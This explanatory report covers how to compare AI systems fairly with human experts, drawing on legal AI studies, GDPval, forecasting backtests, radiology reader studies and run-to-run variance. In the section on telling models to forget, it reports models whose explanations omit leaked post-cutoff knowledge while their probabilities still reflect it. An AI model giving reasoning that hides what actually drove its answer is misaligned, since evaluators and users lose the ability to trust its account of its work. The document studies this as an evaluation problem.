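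That is respectable evidence that these products could answer questions like these at least as well as the lawyers in the study. It is weaker evidence about lawyers in general, because all the lawyers came from one firm. Vals AI describes them only as experienced in research for clients and doesn't say how many there were. The study can't show how much the 69% would have changed with lawyers from another firm.

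Some of the gap may also reflect style. The lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products but more often got only partial credit. Vals AI attributes this to lawyers writing short, direct answers, which can omit points in the model answer. The rule for zero scores may also have helped the AI a little. A third grader checked every zero, which could raise a score but not lower it, so the rule favoured the side with more zeros.

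Some of Vals AI's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by 9. Together these imply an average AI lead of 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points, but the overall scores differ by only 5 to 9. Perhaps the 31 points compare the lawyers with the best of the four AI answers to each question. If so, the figure doesn't measure any single product's lead over the lawyers.

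Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. LexisNexis had pulled out of the first study, citing timing. If vendors with poor results are more likely to leave, the published scores make legal AI as a whole look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant. On the other hand, the study openly reports that the lawyers did better than the AI on four of the ten types of question.

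Praise for newer models often comes with much less evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page quoted the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, who said the model approached legal work the way a sharp lawyer does. The quotation includes no tasks, scores or comparison with actual lawyers, so readers can't check the claim.

### Blind grading and agreement between graders

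Blind grading, in which graders don't know which answers came from the AI, protects a study from graders who want one side to win. Graders can still favour long or polished answers, which AI systems tend to produce. A grader who gives a point for each item on a list will usually give more points to the longer answer. Whether that is a fault depends on the claim, since some clients want every relevant case and others want a clear recommendation in one paragraph. Researchers can reduce the problem by setting the same word limit for both sides, or by checking whether the AI still wins among answers of similar length.

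Studies should also report how often graders agree. The raw percentage can be misleading because graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases in which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share that would result if each kept their own overall pass rate but handed out the passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of essays and agree on 85% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, so the impressive 85% is nearly all due to the high pass rate. (For marks on a scale, a weighted version of kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one.)

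A high kappa doesn't show that the graders are right, because two graders who both favor long answers will agree closely. Calculating kappa requires separate scores, which the bar exam essays lack because their two graders settled each mark together. In the second Vals study, at least two people scored each answer, but the published account of the scoring gives their average without a measure of agreement.

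### GDPval

*GDPval*, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a much broader comparison. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which 220 are public. An expert in the occupation reads the instructions and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each attempt. The human work for each task comes from a single specialist, so the test doesn't compare AI with a team or with the best person in a field. Each occupation also has only five public tasks, far too few to conclude much about any one profession.

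In the first results, graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. That model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which is some reassurance that OpenAI didn't design the test to suit its own models. The paper describes the models as approaching parity but doesn't define how small a gap counts as parity.

Counting ties as successes puts parity above 50%. If two equally good professionals competed and 10% of comparisons were ties, each would win 45% and have a "wins or ties" rate of 55%. An AI with a rate of 50% would therefore be slightly behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

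Scores rose quickly. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed these rates of wins or ties:

- GPT-5.5: 84.9%
- GPT-5.4: 83.0%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67.3%

The way ties are treated could not come close to explaining these results. On tasks of this kind, graders now usually find the best models' work at least as good as an experienced professional's.

More recent results mostly compare models with one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) launch page replaced the win rate against experts with scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval result. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against each other, so a model's rating alone doesn't show how often a human expert would win. On the latest version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5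 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By the usual Elo formula, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

The graders in the original study agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they had only two options and chose each about equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be 0.42. Disagreement on this scale also moves win rates towards 50%. Suppose each grader independently picks the better piece of work with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, and q is about 0.82. A model whose work is better on 40% of tasks would then win 0.40 × 0.82 + 0.60 × 0.18, or about 44% of comparisons. A model that was better on every task would win only 82%. Ties and clearer differences in quality would change these numbers, but a win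 rate in the eighties may be close to the maximum possible with this much disagreement.

OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which is faster and cheaper than the human experts. It agrees with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. On the same assumptions, its kappa is 0.32, about a quarter lower than the humans' 0.42. An AI grader could also be biased towards the kind of work the models produce, and then its errors would all favour the models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human experts, and their headline results come from human graders.

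The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises an AI's work might rate it lower or higher as a result, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Researchers could roughly estimate its size by asking graders to guess which work came from an AI and comparing results for right and wrong guesses.

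Presentation seems to have mattered too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of only 14% on plain text, against 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, which may account for some of the gap. An experiment with GPT-5 provides better evidence. Prompting the model to check its layout and correctness, along with some changes to its software, raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Good formatting is part of professional work, so rewarding it is fair in a test of finished products, but it would be a mistake to treat those 5 points as an improvement in legal or financial judgement.

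A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Those failures make up at most about 2% of all GPT-5's work, but a law firm might care more about them than about the rest. To compare GPT-5's rate of catastrophic failures with that of human professionals, researchers would need to have experts rate the professionals' failures in the same way.

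Finally, GDPval gives the AI unusually complete instructions. Its tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, private software and most of the unwritten knowledge people pick up on the job. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Its results got worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context.

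## Which questions, and whether the answers leaked

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the researchers shortened its instructions. Changing the questions can matter even more and can reverse the result of a comparison. A study supports a claim only about the kind of question it sampled, because an AI that beats lawyers on contract questions may still lose to them on tax questions.

### How the mix of questions can decide the winner

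Suppose an AI and a panel of forecasters answer data questions, about whether a published figure such as a share price will rise, and judgement questions, about one-off events such as a ceasefire. The AI's Brier score is better than the panel's by 0.02 on data questions and worse by 0.03 on judgement questions.

| Data questions | Judgement questions | AI's overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 = −0.005 |
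| 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03 = +0.010 |

The AI and the panel are equally skilled in every row, but the AI scores below the panel on an even mix of questions and above it on an 80/20 mix. As with other biases, adding more questions in the same mix would not remove this one.

Real question sets can be very lopsided. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that 3,220 of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts. The benchmark weights its two question types equally, which limits the effect of this imbalance. They also note that the prediction market Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency, while its rival Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether a user will go to the gym today.

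The choice of topic can make a large difference to the result. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI system with the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting platforms. The system trailed the crowd by 0.004 on sports questions and by 0.075 on arts and recreation. A study of sports alone could have reported that the AI nearly matched the crowd, though Halawi, Zhang and colleagues warn that some of the variation between topics may be noise.

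The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives some questions more influence than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and answers 50% to the rest, for an average score of 0.125. Another always answers 5% on the rare events but has some insight into the others, scoring 0.15 on those instead of 0.25. The second forecaster wins with an average of about 0.10, even though a government worried about rare disasters would much prefer the first.

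### Choosing questions and dropping them

Some questions get into a test because the AI or the experts find them hard, which puts that side at a disadvantage. Suppose a model and a group of experts each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher who wants a challenging test keeps only the 300 questions that the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and the experts still score 70%. A newer model would do better than 0%, but it would probably share some of the old one's weaknesses. Keeping only the questions that the experts got wrong would favour the model instead. The journal cases used to test diagnosis may favour AI in this way, since journals tend to publish cases that puzzled doctors.

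Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 on all questions, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). It beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts that met three conditions: the crowd's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, the question had opened fairly recently, and the search had found at least five relevant articles.

The first condition selects questions that are hard for people. A crowd is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. If such a crowd's forecasts all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, it can expect a Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25. Answering 50% every time gets 0.25, so the system beat a crowd that was doing hardly better than that.

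Halawi and colleagues chose the three conditions using a separate set of earlier questions, which is good practice, and human forecasters also choose what to forecast. Their result is useful for deciding when to consult the system, but it is weak evidence that the system was as good as the crowd in general. The system's lead was also only a little over 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

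Dropping questions after seeing the results can change who comes out ahead. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right and the experts get 74. A researcher rereads the AI's 30 mistakes, decides that 8 of those questions were ambiguous and removes them. The experts had answered 6 of the 8 correctly. The AI now has 70 out of 92, or 76%, and the experts have 68 out of 92, or 74%. Even if all 8 questions were ambiguous, the comparison is biased because the researcher looked for bad questions only among the AI's mistakes.

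Automatic filters can also distort a sample. Halawi and colleagues removed questions with few forecasts or little trading to get rid of trivial ones. Paleka and colleagues found that such filters also remove many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly.

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by fixing the sample before anyone makes a forecast:

- Define the population of questions and the share of each type, then draw questions at random.
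- Write down the reasons for which a question may be dropped.
- Give decisions about ambiguous questions to someone who has not seen the forecasts.
- Publish every question, including the dropped ones, and show whether dropping them changed the result.
- Report the score for each type of question as well as the average.

### The forecasting claims of 2024

In 2024, three research teams reported that language models could forecast about as well as a crowd of people, or nearly as well. Those models are long obsolete, but critics of the research identified problems that newer studies still have to address.

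Halawi and colleagues published first, in February. Their system searched for news, summarised the most relevant articles and combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. Schoenegger and colleagues followed the same month with their crowd of twelve models. In September, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot performed roughly as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and that it was therefore superhuman, because such crowds mostly are.

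| Study | Questions | Backtest? | AI's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | Yes | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | No | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Phan and colleagues, before recalibration | 177 | Yes | 0.0999 | 0.0952 |
| Phan and colleagues, after recalibration | 177 | Yes | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, criticised all three papers in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024). It disclosed that simple superhuman bots would make much of its own work obsolete. This conflict of interest matters more for its overall verdict, that no AI was likely to be close to the crowd, than for its arithmetic, which readers can check against the papers.

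FutureSearch thought Halawi and colleagues' paper was the best of those it reviewed, but objected to the summary, which said that the system "nears" the crowd. The system's score was 0.03 away from the crowd's, and Halawi and colleagues had elsewhere called a difference of 0.02 large. Their search and training had closed about half the gap between the best unaided model, which scored 0.208, and the crowd, which was real progress but still some way from parity.

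Schoenegger and colleagues asked their models each question within 48 hours of its opening, so the outcome could not have leaked. The study's weakness was its margin of 0.081 on the Brier scale. FutureSearch pointed out that someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the crowd, and so would also fall within the margin.

The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Models that tend to lean towards "yes" would have looked better on a set of questions in which more events happened.

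Phan and colleagues reported 87.7% accuracy for their bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question out of 177. Accuracy, like a Brier score, doesn't mean much without some idea of how hard the questions were, and the team did not explain in the announcement how it chose them.

### Recalibrating only one side

On the Brier score, the bot beat the crowd only after recalibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often events actually happen. Phan and colleagues used a common method called Platt scaling:

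ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and q is the adjusted one. Researchers fit a and b to questions with known outcomes, which should not include the test questions. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.89 and a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.11. This helps a forecaster whose forecasts are too close to 0.5. If events that the AI rates at 0.8 happen 89% of the time, the adjustment improves its expected Brier score on them from 0.107 to 0.099.

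The adjustment improved the bot's score by 0.0065, which turned a deficit of 0.0047 into a lead of 0.0018. The crowd's forecasts were not adjusted. Averages of many people's forecasts are often too close to 50% as well, so the crowd might also have gained, and an improvement of 0.002 would have restored its lead. FutureSearch suggested that a fair test of "superhuman" performance would apply the same processing to both sides.

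Someone who wants the most accurate probability can reasonably compare the finished bot's forecast with the crowd's published one. But the bot's lead came from a formula with two adjustable numbers, so it is not evidence that the AI understood events better than the crowd.

### The failed replication

Danny Halawi, first author on the February paper, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. He got a Brier score of 0.195 for the bot and 0.141 for the crowd, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *ai forecasting bots incoming*. The bot trailed the crowd by 0.054, about as much as it would beat someone who always answers 50%.

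Halawi thought Phan and colleagues were wrong to assume that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. The model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. Another critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", one of the bot's example topics, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024.

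The evidence against the bot is incomplete. Phan and colleagues' software did check the dates in web pages and filter out articles that obviously contained later information. Halawi published his replication only as a social media thread, and one commenter wanted somebody else to check it. The new questions were also harder, since the crowd scored 0.141 on them, compared with 0.0952 on the original ones. The bot may have lost its lead because of leakage in the original test, a different mix of questions, or both. Either way, it did not match the crowd on the second set.

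### How answers leak into a backtest

When two scores are close, a leak affecting a single question can decide which is better. The bot's lead of 0.0018 per question adds up to 0.32 over 177 questions. If a leak raised its forecast for one event that happened from 0.4 to 1, its total would improve by 0.36, more than its entire lead.

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which a backtest can go wrong, with examples:

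- A question can reveal its answer just by being in the test. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An AI that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026.
- Web pages can have the wrong date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize. The Nobel committee announced that prize in October.
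- A search engine can use later knowledge to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, gave prominence to US politics, although few people linked the two before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.
- A model can know about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about anything after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. (They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.)
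- The AI can copy human forecasts. People had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI that finds the page can match the crowd without any skill of its own.
- The wording of a question can give the answer away, especially if somebody wrote it after the event. One test asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened.

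Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had the first flaw, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. To measure the effect of wording, they trained a small language model from 2021 on older questions and gave it no news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions generated from news articles, where guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it got only 55%, where guessing gets 50%.

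A question of the form "Will this happen by June?" resolves early only if the event happens. If researchers run the AI halfway between the question's opening date and the date it resolved, an early run is a clue that the answer is yes. Halawi and colleagues avoided this leak by using the scheduled closing date to decide when to run the AI.

Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leakage inflated any published score. Their argument is that readers cannot rule it out.

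Later work has measured how often date filters fail. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches for 393 Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. Some leaks would be hard for any filter to catch. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

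El Lahib and colleagues then had an AI model forecast 93 questions using either clean or leaky pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with leaky ones. The 0.13 difference is far larger than any gap between AI and crowd in the 2024 studies. It overstates the usual effect, though, because the researchers chose only questions with a page that revealed the answer, and they left out the dozens of clean pages that a search would return alongside the leaky ones. The same model also classified which pages were leaky, but its classifications matched those of human judges about three-quarters of the time.

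### Telling a model to forget

Researchers can store old copies of web pages, but they cannot easily remove what a model learned in training. Some have tried telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to use only knowledge from before 2023 stops them from using what they learned about later events. It used nine models and 477 questions, some about events that happened before all the models' training ended and some about events that happened after. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier events. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage.

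The earlier questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both, so better general forecasting doesn't explain its lead on the late-2024 questions.

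Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to catch leaked answers, because a model can leave the outcome out of its explanation and still give a probability that reflects it. When Li and colleagues asked the models to explain their forecasts, about 98% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the models kept much of their advantage.

How well a model can ignore events after a given date when prompted to do so depends partly on the question. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), models changed their answers successfully about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later fact, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model prompted to ignore everything after 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but it may give 2021 because its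 training data covers the pandemic. Forecasting questions are usually more like the Olympics example.

The two studies had different results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the Olympics-style test, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 14% for its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models kept a larger advantage than other models. The difference may be due to the tasks. A reasoning model can work out that the Games were due in 2020, but it is harder for it to work out what probability it would have given an election result before knowing who won.

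Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff date and then recall relevant facts from before it. On Olympics-style questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, but still left a third of the answers contaminated. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25.1%.

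Another approach is to estimate how much a model has memorized and check whether that predicts its success. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for share prices. A model's reading of news headlines appeared to predict the next day's returns, but memorization of the period accounted for part of its success. That part was no longer detectable in 2024, just after the model's training data ended, as one would expect if it came from memorization instead of forecasting.

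### What a strict backtest can support

A strict backtest uses only questions that opened after the model's release, because a model cannot contain news from after it was finished. The backtest also replaces live search with copies of web pages saved before the outcome, and leaves out any question for which one of the possible answers could not yet have been confirmed. Live contests avoid leaked outcomes altogether, but they are slow.

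Some systems that did well in backtests have also done well in live forecasting. The start-up Lightning Rod trained its model Foresight-32B on past events. The model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held back from training, against 0.211 for a much larger general model, and later won a live sports forecasting contest. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was slightly better on live markets than in its first backtest.

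These cases show that a good backtest result can reflect real forecasting skill, but not that backtests accurately measure the gap between AI and experts. The live questions differed from the backtest questions, so similar Brier scores could be a coincidence, and developers are more likely to publicise successes than failures. Some makers of forecasting bots also compete successfully without backtesting.

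A backtest is more useful for choosing between two versions of the same system. If a leak helps both versions equally, the better one will still score higher. Paleka and colleagues caution that some systems may exploit leaks more than others, and a version with a more thorough search might win because it finds more leaked answers.

Strict rules also narrow the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues observe that companies now release models soon after their training data ends and replace them quickly. Few questions open and resolve in that short time, and the ones that do are about the near future. An AI that matches experts at forecasting the next six weeks could still be far behind them at forecasting the next five years.

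## Where random variation comes from

Researchers can choose their questions fairly and prevent every leak, and still get a different result if they repeat the whole study. There are four reasons:

- The new questions may suit the AI better or worse.
- The new experts may be more or less able.
- The AI may answer the same question differently, because language models choose their words partly at random.
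- The new graders may disagree with the old ones, if grading takes judgement.

### Comparing the two sides question by question

Questions that are hard for one side are often hard for the other. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. A paired analysis takes advantage of this. Researchers subtract the experts' score from the AI's on each question, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences. Miller gives the variance of the average difference over n questions, which is the square of the standard error:

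(Var(AI) + Var(experts) − 2 × Cov(AI, experts))/n

The covariance is positive when the AI and the human experts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Treating their scores as independent means assuming the covariance is zero.

In the invented test of 100 questions, the AI got 80 right and the panel got 74. Suppose both were right on 66 questions, the AI alone on 14, the panel alone on 8, and neither on 12. The covariance is 0.66 − 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.068, and the variance per question is 0.160 + 0.192 − 0.136 = 0.216. Accounting for the covariance lowers the standard error from 5.9 points to 4.7 and narrows the 95% interval for the AI's lead from (−5.6, 17.6) to (−3.1, 15.1).

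If the two sides' scores are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference between them. (Miller's formula gives a drop from 1/6 to 1/12, but his worked example gives 1/9.) Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that pairing their scores usually cuts the variance by about half.

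Pairing may reduce the standard error less when one side is human. NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard the models found it. If an AI tended to fail where experts succeed, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to use. Readers can't calculate it from a report that gives only totals, because it requires both sides' results on every question.

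### Adding the experts

Suppose that J experts each answer all n questions, and that the AI answers each question K times. The variance of the AI's average lead over the experts is:

Q/n + E/J + I/(n × J) + R/(n × K)

- Q is the variance between questions in the AI's expected lead over the average expert.
- E is the variance in the experts' true accuracy, meaning what each would score on an endless supply of such questions.
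- I covers individual experts' strengths and slips on particular questions, such as a cardiologist's advantage on a heart case.
- R is the variance between the AI's answers to the same question.

Grading can add a similar term, G/H, when H graders each mark every answer but differ in how much they favour the AI's. A harsh grader who marks both sides down equally doesn't affect the difference. A preference that all graders share is a bias, and hiring more graders won't remove it.

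Researchers see the question, individual and run terms together, as the spread of the paired difference from question to question. Suppose that this spread has a standard deviation of 50 points, and that experts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points. With 100 questions and 5 experts, the standard error is:

√(50²/100 + 8²/5) = √(25 + 12.8) = 6.1 points

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(2.5 + 12.8) = 3.9 points. Adding more questions could not bring it below √12.8 = 3.6 points, because that much comes from the experts alone.

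An analysis that included only the variation between questions would leave out the variation between experts. If the five experts happen to be weak, the AI's lead grows by the same amount on average for every kind of question, so the spread between questions doesn't change. With 1,000 questions, such an analysis would give a standard error of 1.6 points, and a 6-point lead would have a p-value of about 0.0002. Including the variation between experts raises the p-value to about 0.13.

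The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The researchers drew the experts at random, and independently of each other, from the population that the claim is about. Five colleagues who trained at the same hospital probably resemble each other more than five doctors from across the country.
- They also drew the questions independently.
- Every expert answered every question, and the baseline is the experts' average score.
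- The researchers know both standard deviations. The 8 points refer to true accuracy, and the scores of real experts on a short test will vary more than that because of luck.

Random variation is harder to measure when the experts form a panel that agrees on one answer to each question, as in the invented test. This gives a sample of only one panel, and its answers can't show how differently another panel would have scored.

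### "These experts" or "experts like these"

Whether to include the expert term depends on the claim. Statisticians call the experts "fixed" if the claim is about these particular people, and "random" if they stand for a larger group. With fixed experts, researchers can drop the expert term of 12.8, but they can say only that the AI outperformed these five doctors on questions like these. They have to keep the term to say that the AI outperforms doctors like these.

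People sometimes need a fixed analysis. A hospital that wants to know whether software reads scans better than its own five radiologists doesn't need to generalise to other radiologists. Questions can be fixed too, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those questions.

Treating experts as random in the analysis doesn't make them representative. If they all come from one firm, as the lawyers in the second Vals study did, the result applies only to lawyers at very similar firms.

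Some studies treat experts as fixed without saying so. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which tested AI models on difficult scans, averaged the scores of four qualified radiologists on each case before comparing them with the models. This removed the differences between the radiologists from the main significance tests. The results can show that a model did better or worse than those four people, but the p-values don't account for how another four would have done.

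### Many readers and many cases

Radiology researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because radiologists vary a lot in how well they read the same images. In their standard design, called multi-reader, multi-case, several radiologists read the same set of images. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the typical size as 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 patients with a disease, and a similar number without it. Most of these studies compare two imaging techniques, and every radiologist reads every patient's images from both.

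The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), as in the prostate-scan study. An AUC is calculated from the whole set of cases, so individual cases have no AUC to subtract. There are two main ways to handle this.

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method gives each case a score, called a pseudovalue, that is roughly the case's contribution to a reader's AUC. With N cases, the pseudovalue is N × (AUC with all cases) − (N − 1) × (AUC without this case). Analysis of variance then divides the variation in the pseudovalues among readers, cases and combinations of the two.

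The Obuchowski-Rockette method models each reader's AUC directly, as the sum of five parts:

overall average + effect of the technique + reader's general skill + reader's particular skill with that technique + error

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, and an easy set raises everyone's AUC. The model therefore has separate covariances for the same reader using different techniques, different readers using the same technique, and different readers using different techniques. Researchers can estimate these covariances by leaving out one case at a time, as in the other method. Adding cases reduces the error but not the differences between readers. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives a worked example in which doubling the number of cases halves the error variance and leaves the variance between readers unchanged.

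Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain that the two methods are equivalent when both estimate the AUC in the same way and leave out one case at a time. They also show how much more evidence a broader claim needs. In their example, researchers with five radiologists want an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 between two kinds of MRI display.

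| Radiologists | Cases | What the result covers | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | These radiologists, patients like these | 126 |
| Random | Fixed | Radiologists like these, these patients | 166 |
| Random | Random | Radiologists and patients like these | 213 |

With only three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough if both radiologists and cases are treated as random. Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four radiologists to make a claim about radiologists in general, and treating the radiologists as fixed if there are fewer.

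An AI tested on its own is more like an extra reader than a new imaging technique, so the textbook chapter *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* subtracts the software's AUC from each radiologist's and analyses the differences. It applies this method to an older program for finding breast cancer, which had an AUC of 0.817, compared with an average of 0.849 for nine radiologists. When the cases were treated as fixed, the radiologists' lead of 0.032 had a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.054 and a p-value of 0.012. When the cases were also treated as random, the interval widened to between −0.031 and 0.095, and the p-value rose to 0.32.

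The published estimates imply that the choice of cases accounted for about 90% of the variance in that lead. In the invented study with 1,000 questions and five experts, the choice of experts accounted for more than 80%. Researchers usually can't tell in advance which will matter more, so they should include both.

A few studies recruit so many experts that it hardly matters which ones happened to take part. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* tested eight commercial AI models against 204 radiologists from 11 countries, and found an AUC of 0.87 for the AI and 0.96 for the radiologists. If experts' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points, a random sample of 204 would add only about 0.6 points to the standard error.

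### Running the same model again

Developers can reduce a model's randomness by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Answers can still change at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of AI agents that build websites, compared two runs of the same model at that setting, and 11.5% of the 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that agents also use websites and other tools that may respond differently each time.

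Overall scores are steadier than individual answers because most of the changes cancel out. If each of the 113 tasks that switched in *WatchPoint* was equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the total would typically change by about √113, or 11 tasks. That is 1.1 percentage points. Measurements on other tests are of a similar size:

- In *AgentLens* (2026), half of the 32 scenarios changed outcome at least once in five runs of one model, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.
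- *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of using particle physics software, ran ten models five times each and found an average standard deviation of about 1.3 points.
- *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each. Standard deviations were above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, and results varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Scores on small tests can vary more between runs. For the Arabic-language models in *Jais 3* (2026), almost 90% of results varied by less than a point between runs, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a test of 100 questions. Ratings can also exaggerate the variation. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that, on the same programming problems, MiniMax-M2 had an average contest rating of 1832 in one run and 1483 in another.

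Run-to-run variation of a point or two matters if an AI leads the experts by 2 points, but not if it leads by 20. It also lets developers choose a flattering run to report. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 2.3 points above the model's true average.

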